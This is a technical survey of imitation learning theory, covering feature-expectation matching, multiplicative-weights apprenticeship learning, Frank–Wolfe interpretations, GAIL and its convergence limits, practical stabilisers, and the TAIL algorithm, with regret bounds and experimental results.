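The earliest methods of this kind return a mixture of policies, so they don't need the last policy to converge. They also give the adversary much less to choose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features of the state, such as a car's lane and its distance from the car ahead. The designer has to list the features but doesn't have to know how the expert trades them off. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, a policy's feature expectations are its expected totals over an episode, and its value is a weighted sum of those totals:

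$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\phi(s_h)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],\qquad V(\pi)=\langle w^*,\mu(\pi)\rangle .$$

A learner that matches the expert's $k$ totals therefore matches the expert's value, whatever the true weights $w^*$ are. The early papers discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step instead of ending each episode after $H$ steps. The bounds below replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$, as Xu and colleagues (2023) do.

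### Matching the totals by projection

Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm keeps a mixture of policies with feature totals $\bar\mu$, and compares it with the totals $\hat\mu^E$ estimated from the demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

1. Set the reward weights to $w=\hat\mu^E-\bar\mu$, which rewards the features on which the mixture falls short.
2. Plan the best policy for that reward and compute its totals $\mu$.
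3. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\hat\mu^E$ on the line between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, and adjust the mixture to match.

Later papers call this feature-expectation matching, or FEM. In the one-state game with a 70–30 expert, FEM finishes in one round. It starts from action 1, plans action 2, and finds that the expert lies on the line between them, at 70% of one and 30% of the other.

In general it takes longer. With features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that each round multiplies the squared distance by at most $kH^2/(kH^2+\varepsilon^2)$ while the distance is above $\varepsilon$. For 10 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, this factor is 1000/1001, which gives a bound of about 6,900 rounds. The bound is of order $(kH^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(kH/\varepsilon)$.

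Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style. The reward weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one, although the theory doesn't guarantee that these weights are meaningful. They had no true reward to score the policies against and picked one policy from each run by inspection.

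### The multiplicative-weights update

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a zero-sum game and called their algorithm MWAL, for "multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning". Later comparisons, including those by Ho and Ermon, call it GTAL. The policy player still plans a best response in every round. The adversary now chooses weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, a set known as the simplex. It starts with equal weights and, after seeing the totals $\mu^{(t)}$ of the latest policy, sets

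$$w^{(t+1)}_i=\frac{w^{(t)}_i\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(\hat\mu^E_i-\mu^{(t)}_i)\big)}{\sum_j w^{(t)}_j\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(\hat\mu^E_j-\mu^{(t)}_j)\big)},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{4H}\ln\!\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln k}{T}}\Big).$$

A feature gains weight when the expert scores higher on it than the learner, and loses weight when the learner scores higher. Because these changes multiply, the weights depend on every earlier round, which the one-state game showed is necessary. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* makes the same argument for multiplicative weights.

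The update is closely related to online gradient descent, because taking logarithms turns its multiplications into additions. Up to a common constant, the log-weights are sums of the same differences that gradient descent adds to the reward. In the one-state game, with each action as a feature and $\eta=1$, the weight on action 1 goes from 0.50 to 0.35 and then to 0.69, while its reward under gradient descent went from 0 to −0.3 and then to 0.4. Action 1 has the higher weight exactly when it had the higher reward under gradient descent, so the planner gives the same ten replies, and their average again matches the expert.

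The regret proof also carries over, with the relative entropy $\sum_i u_i\ln(u_i/w_i)$ in place of half the squared Euclidean distance. From equal weights, the relative entropy to any point of the simplex is at most $\ln k$. The other term depends only on the largest entry of the gradient, which is at most $H$ for features between 0 and 1. With the best step size this gives

$$\frac{R_T}{T}\le H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{2H^2\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ rounds are enough.}$$

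Syed and Schapire allow features between −1 and 1, which doubles the largest gradient entry and quadruples the number of rounds. Their bound is still of order $H^2\ln k/\varepsilon^2$. It has a factor of $\ln k$ where the projection method's bound has a factor slightly larger than $k$, and the final mixture contains fewer policies.

The number of demonstrations needed also falls, from order $(kH^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln k$ to order $(H^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln k$. This improvement comes from a tighter error bound, not from the new algorithm. If the true reward is a weighted average of features, the error in the expert's total reward is at most the largest error in any of the expert's feature totals. Syed and Schapire believed, after corresponding with Abbeel, that the smaller number also applies to the projection method.

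### How the learner can beat the expert

The projection method guarantees almost the same value as the expert, so a bad expert produces a bad learner. MWAL can do better because its non-negative weights encode the designer's knowledge of which direction is good for each feature, such as more speed or fewer collisions.

Consider a one-step task with two good features. The expert's action scores 0.4 on both. A second action scores 1 and 0.2, and a third scores 0.2 and 1. Neither alternative beats the expert on both features, but choosing between them with a fair coin scores 0.6 on both. Whatever non-negative weights the adversary picks, this mixture leads the expert by 0.2. Syed and Schapire write $v^*$ for the largest lead that the learner can secure against the worst weights, and their guarantee is

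$$V(\bar\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi^E)+v^*-\varepsilon .$$

The lead $v^*$ is never negative. By the minimax theorem, $v^*$ is the same if the adversary commits to its weights before the learner chooses a policy. The learner can then choose the best policy for the resulting fixed reward, which does at least as well as the expert.

If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, because any difference from the expert's totals is a loss under some choice of weights, so the learner can at best match the expert. In the example, it goes back to 0.4 on both features. Doubling the list adds few rounds, since it only changes $\ln k$ to $\ln 2k$. Assuming the wrong sign does more harm. If the first feature is bad and is the only one that matters, the coin-flip mixture is 0.2 worse than the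 expert.

Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A fast expert who ignored other cars had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method copied that rate, while MWAL drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method copied this behaviour too, but MWAL drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

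MWAL also drove at medium speed without collisions or off-road events when it had no demonstrations, a version of the game in which the expert's totals are set to zero. So the improvement over the bad expert came from the features. The fast expert did influence the result, because an adversary can put all the weight on speed. The learner therefore has to avoid falling far behind the expert on speed, even if this causes some collisions.

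### What the adversary's geometry costs

The logarithm in MWAL's bound comes from combining a simplex of rewards with a distance that suits it. As an example, we can use the earlier task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, now with 10 features between 0 and 1 and a target average regret of at most 1. The adversary uses online gradient descent when the rewards come from the Euclidean ball or the box.

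| Rewards open to the adversary | Rounds | In the example | What a small regret guarantees, with exact expert data and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex: non-negative feature weights summing to 1 | $2H^2\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ | 461 | At most $\varepsilon$ worse than the expert on any weighted average of the features |
| Ball: feature weights of Euclidean length at most 1 | $kH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 | Within $\varepsilon$ of the expert on any such weighted sum, whatever the signs |
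| Box: any value from −1 to 1 on each state-action pair at each step | $2H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 16,000 | Within $\varepsilon$ of the expert on any reward in that range |

With 1,000 features, the simplex would need 1,382 rounds and the ball 100,000. The number of rounds for the box doesn't depend on the features. The box takes more rounds in the ten-feature example because it protects the learner against rewards that those features can't express.

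The simplex loses its advantage if we need the same guarantee as the box gives. If we make each combination of step, state and action its own feature and include the negatives of these 800 features, a small regret bounds the largest error in any single entry of the occupancy measure. To guarantee that the 800 errors sum to less than 1, we need the largest to be below 1/800, which raises the bound to about 9.4 million rounds. The bound for a ball large enough to contain the box is 16,000 rounds, the same as for the box, because the proof for the box used only the distance from its centre to a corner. Multiplicative weights are therefore a good choice when the designer trusts a list of features, but not when the goal is to cover every possible reward.

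### The projection method as Frank–Wolfe

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set without projecting onto it. In each round, it finds the point of the set that minimises a linear approximation of the function and moves towards that point. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) showed that Abbeel and Ng's method is this algorithm applied to $\tfrac12\|\mu-\hat\mu^E\|^2$. The gradient at $\bar\mu$ is $\bar\mu-\hat\mu^E$, so minimising the linear approximation means planning with reward weights $\hat\mu^E-\bar\mu$. Abbeel and Ng's move to the closest point on the line is an exact search for the best step length.

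Despite its name, the projection method never projects onto the set of achievable totals. This matters because that set can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, which grow exponentially in number with the number of states. Standard Frank–Wolfe theory also gives a bound of order $kH^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, without the logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

A variant with "away steps" can be much faster. Ordinary Frank–Wolfe can shrink an unhelpful early policy's share only by adding other policies, while an away step reduces its weight directly. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exponent in this rate is $C^2/(8kH^2)$, where $C$ measures how far each face of the set is from the corners outside it. If $C$ is tiny, the new bound beats the old one only when the target error is below roughly $C$.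 The variant converged faster than the original in a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, with results averaged over ten runs.

The same paper argues that methods built on a no-regret adversary need at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. This is a limit on what a worst-case regret bound can prove, and a particular game can still converge faster, as the one-state game showed.

### One scheme for all of these methods

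The follow-up on convex Markov decision processes, by Zahavy and colleagues in 2021, extends the game from distances to any convex function $f$ of the occupancy measure. They rewrite the function as

$$f(d)=\max_{\lambda}\ \langle\lambda,d\rangle-f^*(\lambda),\qquad f^*(\lambda)=\max_{d}\ \langle\lambda,d\rangle-f(d).$$

A cost player chooses $\lambda$, and a policy player does reinforcement learning with $-\lambda$ as the reward. If $f$ is a distance from the expert given by some norm, its conjugate $f^*$ is finite only when $\lambda$ has dual norm at most 1. This generalises the L1 case, where $\lambda$ is restricted to a box. For any such pair of players, the value of $f$ at the averaged occupancy measure exceeds the optimum by at most the sum of the players' average regrets.

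Existing algorithms differ in the objective and the two players. In the table, "follow the leader" means choosing the cost that would have been best against all earlier rounds together. The last two imitation methods, one of which is from *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021), replace full planning with small policy updates.

| Method | Objective | Cost player | Policy player |
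|---|---|---|---|
| Projection method (FEM) | Squared Euclidean distance | Follow the leader | Best response |
| MWAL (GTAL) | Largest difference on any feature | Multiplicative weights | Best response |
| Online apprenticeship learning | Largest value gap over a set of costs | Online mirror descent | Small updates |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | A Kullback–Leibler divergence | Follow the leader | Small updates |
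| Pure exploration, with no expert | Negative entropy of the visits | Follow the leader | Best response |

For the squared distance, the leader is the gradient at the average of all earlier policies, which is the reward the projection method uses. Shani and colleagues instead describe the cost player in this method as giving the best response. The two descriptions agree because the cost player responds to the whole mixture of policies rather than to the latest one.

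Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm chooses the reward on which the expert has the largest margin over every earlier policy. In 2021, Zahavy and colleagues described it as a "fully corrective" Frank–Wolfe method, which has a better theoretical convergence rate because it recomputes the best mixture of all past policies in every round. They also wrote that the 2004 experiments showed this advantage, but Abbeel and Ng reported similar speeds for the two algorithms on their 128-by-128 grid, with the projection method slightly ahead.

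### Learning the dynamics from the expert alone

All these bounds on the number of rounds assume that the policy player can plan, which requires the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate them from the demonstrations. The learner uses its estimates for state-action pairs that the expert visited often, and assumes that every other pair leads to a "dead state". This keeps the planner close to the expert's usual behaviour, but the expert has to visit the important pairs many times.

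Xu and colleagues' 2023 comparison shows how demanding this is. They converted the old results to episodes of fixed length, with one feature per state-action pair, and left out constants and logarithms. The last column uses the same example task, with a target gap of 1.

| Method | Order of expert trajectories | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $H^2S/\varepsilon$ | 2,000 |
| FEM | $H^2S/\varepsilon^2+H^8S^3A/\varepsilon^5$ | 3.2 trillion |
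| GTAL | $H^2S/\varepsilon^2+H^6S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | 32 billion |

The first term for FEM and GTAL accounts for estimating the expert's visits, and the second accounts for estimating the dynamics. These are upper bounds, so the methods may need far fewer trajectories in practice. Still, the bounds give no theoretical reason to prefer either method to cloning when demonstrations are the only data.

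The three-state example shows a more basic obstacle, which is that the expert's recordings can't show where an action the expert never takes would lead. Matching beat cloning there because the planner used the true transitions, in which the wrong action in $s^2$ leads to the bad state. The two recordings contain no action in $s^2$ at step one, so in the estimated model both actions lead to the dead state. The planner then can't distinguish the expert's action from the wrong one, and matching loses its advantage over cloning. More demonstrations would eventually show the expert's choice in $s^2$, but cloning could copy it from them too. To learn where the other action leads, the learner has to try it or use a source other than this expert.

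## GAIL: the neural-network game and the limits of its guarantees

Ho and Ermon published generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. The learner finds out where actions lead by trying them in a simulator, and a neural network that can represent a very wide range of rewards replaces the designer's list of features. GAIL made the imitation game practical for large problems, such as a simulated humanoid whose state takes 376 numbers to describe. However, the regret argument doesn't carry over to neural networks, and later theory has recovered only parts of it.

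### A penalty instead of a fixed set of rewards

Ho and Ermon write the game with costs, $c=-w$. The adversary may choose any cost function, but it pays a convex penalty $\psi(c)$ for its choice. The policy player gets a bonus for its entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$, the expected total of $-\log\pi_h(a\mid s)$ over an episode, which is larger when the policy acts more randomly. With exact expert data, the game is

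$$\min_\pi\ \max_c\ \langle c,\ d^{\pi}-d^{\pi^E}\rangle-\psi(c)-\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi).$$

For a fixed policy, the most the adversary can get from the first two terms is the convex conjugate of the penalty, evaluated at the difference $x=d^\pi-d^{\pi^E}$:

$$\psi^*(x)=\max_c\ \langle c,x\rangle-\psi(c).$$

The policy player therefore minimises $\psi^*(d^\pi-d^{\pi^E})-\lambda\mathcal H(\pi)$, and the penalty determines how the game measures a mismatch. A penalty that is zero inside a set of rewards and infinite outside it recovers the earlier games, where that set was a box, ball or simplex. A constant penalty lets the adversary drive the objective to infinity for any mismatch, so the learner has to match the data exactly. With a small sample, this would forbid every state-action pair missing from the recordings.

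GAIL uses a penalty between these extremes. It allows only negative costs and averages over the expert's own data:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(c)=\langle d^{\pi^E}, g(c)\rangle,\qquad g(x)=-x-\log(1-e^{x})\ \text{ for } x<0.$$

To find the conjugate, take a single state-action pair that the learner visits with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $q$. The adversary maximises $(p-q)c-q\,g(c)$, which simplifies to $pc+q\log(1-e^c)$. Writing $D=e^c$, a number between 0 and 1, turns this into

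$$p\log D+q\log(1-D).$$

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that assigns probability $D$ to the pair having come from the learner. So the adversary can be an ordinary classifier, called the discriminator, and the cost is $\log D$. The best classifier sets $D=p/(p+q)$. Substituting this and summing over all pairs gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each measure to their average, and is zero only when the two measures are equal.

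In the one-state game with a 70–30 expert, suppose the learner mixes its actions 50–50. The best discriminator outputs 0.42 on action 1 and 0.63 on action 2, so the costs are −0.88 and −0.47. Action 1 has the lower cost, so the learner should take it more often. Once the learner reaches 70–30, the best discriminator outputs ½ on both actions, and their costs are equal.

### Learning a cost first leads to the same policy

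Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning, followed by reinforcement learning on the cost it finds, gives the same policy as matching occupancies directly. With $\lambda=1$, the proof goes as follows:

1. Write the payoff as a function $L(d,c)$ of the learner's occupancy measure $d$ and the cost $c$. It is concave in $c$ because the penalty is convex. It is *strictly* convex in $d$ because entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure.
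2. Let $d_A$ be the solution of the matching problem, in which the policy player commits first. Let $\tilde c$ be the cost that inverse reinforcement learning finds, which is the adversary's best choice when it commits first. By the minimax theorem, $(d_A,\tilde c)$ is a saddle point.
3. So $d_A$ is a best response to $\tilde c$. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ also returns a best response to $\tilde c$. A strictly convex function has only one minimiser, so the two are the same.

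The last step depends on the entropy term. Without it, the planner in the one-state game could return the 70–30 mix only if the actions' costs tied, and then only by chance. With it, the best response picks an action of cost $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$. Costs of $-\log 0.7$ and $-\log 0.3$, about 0.36 and 1.20, then produce exactly the 70–30 mix.

The proof also assumes that a best cost exists. If the penalty is constant and the expert never takes action 2, that action would need an infinite cost, so no best cost exists. In their experiments, Ho and Ermon set $\lambda=0$ on every task but one. With $\lambda=0$, the saddle-point policy still minimises the divergence, but planning against the final cost may not recover that policy.

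### The algorithm and its results

GAIL doesn't solve either player's problem fully. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights, so that it separates these pairs from the expert's a little better.
3. Take one policy step to reduce the expected total of $\log D$. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step.

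"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true costs. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The paper compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with neural-network versions of the two feature-based methods, FEM and GTAL, which had the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL. The table shows average scores on five of the tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations.

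| Task (demonstrations) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (4) | −43 | −4 | −11 | – | – | −67 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

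GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with about 200 recorded state-action pairs. FEM and GTAL did much worse than random on Ant, evidently because their features didn't capture what mattered for the task. On Reacher, where a simple arm has to touch a target, behavioral cloning did better than GAIL when there were few demonstrations.

GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but it needs many interactions with the environment. Training took 25 million state-action pairs on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid, comparable to learning from the true reward. For the walking and running tasks, Ho and Ermon measured variation over 50 episodes but not over repeated training runs, so their results don't show how often training fails.

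### Which parts of the regret argument fail

GAIL lacks all three things the earlier guarantee required: an adversary with low regret, a policy player that plans a best response, and an average over all rounds.

The payoff is concave in a table of costs, but not in the weights of a network that produces them, as a network with two weights shows. In the one-state game, let the reward be $uv$ on action 1 and $-uv$ on action 2, with $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1. If the learner always takes action 1, the adversary's payoff is $-0.6\,uv$. Its gradient is zero at $u=v=0$, so weights that start there never change. Fixed weights of $u=1$, $v=-1$ would have earned 0.6 in every round, so the adversary's regret after $T$ rounds is $0.6\,T$. The policy doesn't change either, since both actions earn 0, and the learner remains a bad imitator. Random starting weights avoid this particular failure, but there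 is no general regret bound for gradient steps on deep networks.

Even without a neural network, the logarithms violate an assumption of the regret bound for online gradient descent. The bound requires bounded gradients, but the slope of $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ grows without limit as $D$ approaches 0 or 1.

One TRPO step leaves the policy far from a best response, and neural policies have no general regret bound that could replace the best-response assumption. GAIL also keeps the last policy instead of the average, and the successive policies can cycle around the solution even when their average converges.

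### What convergence theory recovers

The 2019 paper *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the policy is a matrix that multiplies the state. The payoff isn't convex in this matrix, and some matrices make the system unstable, with an infinite total cost. Alternating gradient steps still converge if the ratio of the two step sizes stays within a certain range. The policy may become unstable if the costs change too fast for it to adapt, and the convergence proof fails if they change too slowly. The squared gradient falls below $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and under further conditions the distance to the saddle point eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round.

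This result applies to the last policy, but it assumes exact gradients, exact expert data, a stable starting policy and a strongly convex penalty on the costs. The penalty also shifts the saddle point, so the policy at that point may not exactly match the expert's.

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) allows general dynamics but proves a weaker guarantee. Its alternating algorithm uses a reward that is a linear combination of fixed features, with a quadratic penalty. After order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, with batches of order $1/\varepsilon$ samples, at least one round has an expected squared gradient below $\varepsilon$. This guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes give almost no first-order improvement, and the policy there may still be bad.

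They also bound the error caused by having few demonstrations. If the expert's behaviour soon stops depending on where it started, the error in average reward per step is roughly the square root of (complexity of the reward class) / (total recorded steps). Both longer demonstrations and more of them therefore help. A small reward class needs less data, but it may fail to distinguish a bad policy from the expert's. In tests on three control tasks, a neural reward did slightly better than the fixed-feature version, but its training was slower and less stable.

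Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove convergence to a global optimum. They swap the roles in the regret argument. In every round, the adversary takes many gradient steps, until its reward is nearly the worst for the current policy, and then the policy takes one small step. Each round's payoff is then close to that policy's own distance from the expert, minus the penalty. If the average payoff is near the optimum, a policy drawn at random from all the rounds is also near it on average, whereas with a best-responding policy player, every individual policy could be bad.

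The table translates their bounds into episodes of length $H$.

| Policy update | Error after $T$ rounds | Samples for error $\varepsilon$, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, or Frank–Wolfe | $H^3/\sqrt T$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Natural gradient, with a general policy class | $H^2/\sqrt T$, plus the error of the policy class | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| TRPO | $H^2/\sqrt T$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
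| TRPO with an entropy bonus | $H^3/T$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

All the updates except the natural gradient work on a table of action probabilities. All of them need the environment to mix quickly under every policy and the payoff, including the penalty, to be strongly concave in the reward's weights. Guan and colleagues note that practitioners often add a strongly convex penalty anyway, but for a network the penalty has to outweigh the network's own curvature. In the two-weight example, the payoff is $2(0.7-x)\,uv$ when the learner takes action 1 with probability $x$. A penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ makes this strongly concave for every $x$ only if $\mu$ is above 1.4. The adversary's best choice is then always $u=v=0$, which gives every policy the same score, so the theorem still holds but doesn't show that the learner imitates the expert.

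### A reward that changes gradually

In 2022, Han, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to bring a regret bound back into a practical method. Their algorithm, MD-AIRL, doesn't use the discriminator's output directly as the whole reward. It trains an estimate $\hat\pi^E_t$ of the expert's policy with the help of a discriminator, and then looks for a target policy between this estimate and the learner's current policy $\pi_t$:

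$$\min_{\pi}\ \ \eta_t\,B(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi^E_t)+(1-\eta_t)\,B(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\qquad\text{in every state.}$$

Here $B$ is a Bregman divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reward is the one that makes the target policy optimal. In the Kullback–Leibler case, it is the logarithm of the target's action probabilities. If the learner chooses between two actions with 50–50 probability, the estimate is 70–30 and $\eta_t=0.2$, the target takes action 1 about 54% of the time, so a single bad estimate can change the reward only slightly.

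With step sizes of $4/(t+1)$, Han and colleagues prove that the policy approaches its limit at a rate of $1/T$ and give a bound of the same order for the average regret. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ of online gradient descent. The coin-flip argument doesn't rule this out, because it used linear losses and the losses here are curved.

However, the regret in this bound measures how well the policies follow the changing estimates of the expert, not how well an adversary chooses rewards, so it can't be substituted into the earlier bound on the imitation gap. If the estimates stay biased, the policy converges to the wrong behaviour. The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches each target exactly, that the learner visits all states, and that the divergence is bounded and smooth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence violates the last condition when a policy gives some action zero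 probability. In practice, MD-AIRL adds a second discriminator's score to the reward to correct which states the learner visits, a departure from the theory that Han and colleagues list as a limitation.

They compared MD-AIRL with RAIRL, an earlier adversarial method with the same choice of regularisers but no gradual update. On four simulated robots, MD-AIRL had higher average scores and less variation in 30 of 32 settings. It was also more robust to noise in the demonstrations. With one regulariser and slight noise, MD-AIRL scored 3,624 on the Walker2d robot, while RAIRL scored 2,732. Many other differences were smaller than the variation between runs, as on Hopper, where the scores were 3,669 and 3,636.

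### Stabilising the game in practice

Much recent work still uses GAIL's basic loop, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, and inherits its instability. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the discriminator commonly becomes overconfident early in training, which can cause sudden spikes in the reward.

A discriminator can also separate the learner from the expert too well. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this problem in adversarial motion priors, a GAIL-like method for physically simulated characters, where the discriminator learns to separate the two sets of data perfectly early in training. If the learner and the expert never visit the same pairs, the best discriminator outputs $D=1$ everywhere the learner goes, and every one of those pairs has a cost of 0. The Jensen–Shannon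 divergence is then at its maximum however close the learner is to the expert, so the learner gets no signal about how to move closer. *NEAR* instead learns its reward from the expert's data without an adversary.

Training can remain unstable after the policy reaches expert level. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that plans with a learned model, failed to maintain expert-level performance on some tasks as training continued. This is a practical reason to worry about keeping only the last policy.

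Smooth training curves can also mislead. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL with several stabilisers to play a table game in which a peg hits a ball. After about 5 million steps, the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, and its loss was 0.68, close to the 0.69 of guessing. These results would indicate success if the discriminator were strong, but it had mainly learned that experts keep the peg near the ball, and the learner played badly. The guarantee needs the payoff to be small even against a better adversary, and a small payoff against the current one doesn't ensure that.

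Some common stabilisers resemble ingredients of the regret argument. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three of them:

- A buffer keeps examples from earlier rounds, so that the discriminator depends on more than the latest policy.
- The discriminator takes several steps for each policy step, which brings it closer to a best response.
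- Clipping keeps the rewards between two fixed limits, like the box of rewards in the original game.

None of this restores the proof, since the networks are still non-convex.

Another approach changes how the discriminator's output becomes a reward. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's visits to a state-action pair. GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, is then $\log(1+e^\ell)$. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose and recombine reward formulas. They tested 200 candidates on a small version of the game Space Invaders and chose the one that brought the learner's behaviour closest to the expert's. This formula, which they call DAIL, simplifies to $\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The table compares it with GAIL and with AIRL, a 2018 variant.

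| Reward | Learner visits far too often ($\ell=-2$) | Perfect match ($\ell=0$) | Learner visits far too rarely ($\ell=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

GAIL still gives 18% of the matched reward at $\ell=-2$, a level typical of nearly random behaviour, while DAIL gives less than 1%. AIRL's negative rewards can teach a learner to end the episode early, where the task allows it. On Space Invaders, DAIL's scores were 12.5% higher than GAIL's, and it also did better on most measures in games and robot tasks outside the search. The advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised. DAIL beat GAIL under three of five regularisation settings and lost under the other two, one of which was no regularisation. DAIL's formula doesn't correspond to a valid divergence of the usual kind, so Chirra and colleagues have no theoretical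 guarantee for it.

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would greatly reduce the environment interaction GAIL needs. Later experiments found little benefit, because the cloned policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this decline to the first reward, which is still random when training begins. In the version they analyse, every later reward is a best response to the current policy, so the random first reward adds an error of at most $2H/T$ to the bound.

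They call this the dominant error, but their bound supports that only when demonstrations are plentiful. For the task with 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and 1,000 demonstrations, the reward error is at most $20/T$. The error from the policy updates is larger in every round, at about $28/\sqrt T$ ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their remedy is cheap in any case. They start with the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the reward. If the expert maximises reward plus entropy, then

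$$\log\pi^E_h(a\mid s)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]-V_h(s),$$

where $V_h(s)$ is the best total of reward and entropy from state $s$ onwards. Over an episode, the $V$ terms cancel except at the starting state, which is the same for all policies on average. So this reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and a single round of cloning supplies both the policy and the reward. Xu and colleagues prove a better bound than for a random start, and report better results than existing adversarial methods.

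Researchers who want guarantees for the whole game have mostly replaced GAIL's updates with low-regret ones. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) cites methods that do this for the policy, the reward or both.

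## TAIL: online gradient descent when the environment's dynamics are known

The simplest of these low-regret algorithms returns to a table of rewards, with one entry for each step, state and action, and updates the table by online gradient descent. Xu and colleagues published it in 2021 as TAIL (transition-aware adversarial imitation learning). The learner has access to the transition probabilities, so it can plan exactly and compute the occupancy measure of any policy. It also uses these probabilities to estimate the expert's occupancy measure more accurately from the same demonstrations.

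### The algorithm line by line

1. Split the $N$ demonstrations at random into two equal halves and use them to compute an estimate $\tilde d^{E}$ of the expert's occupancy measure.
2. In each round, plan for the current reward, up to an error of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and compute the occupancy measure of the resulting policy.
3. Take a projected gradient step on the reward.
4. After $T$ rounds, average the occupancy measures and read off the policy by division.

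Only the first line is new. The others are the loop from the regret argument, with $\tilde d^{E}$ in place of the recorded frequencies $\hat d^{E}$. The guarantee assumes a deterministic expert and episodes of at least five steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be a target gap below $H$ and $\delta$ a failure probability. If

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{SA}{8T}},\qquad T\gtrsim\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad N\gtrsim\frac{H^{3/2}S}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{HS}{\delta},$$

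then the imitation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants.

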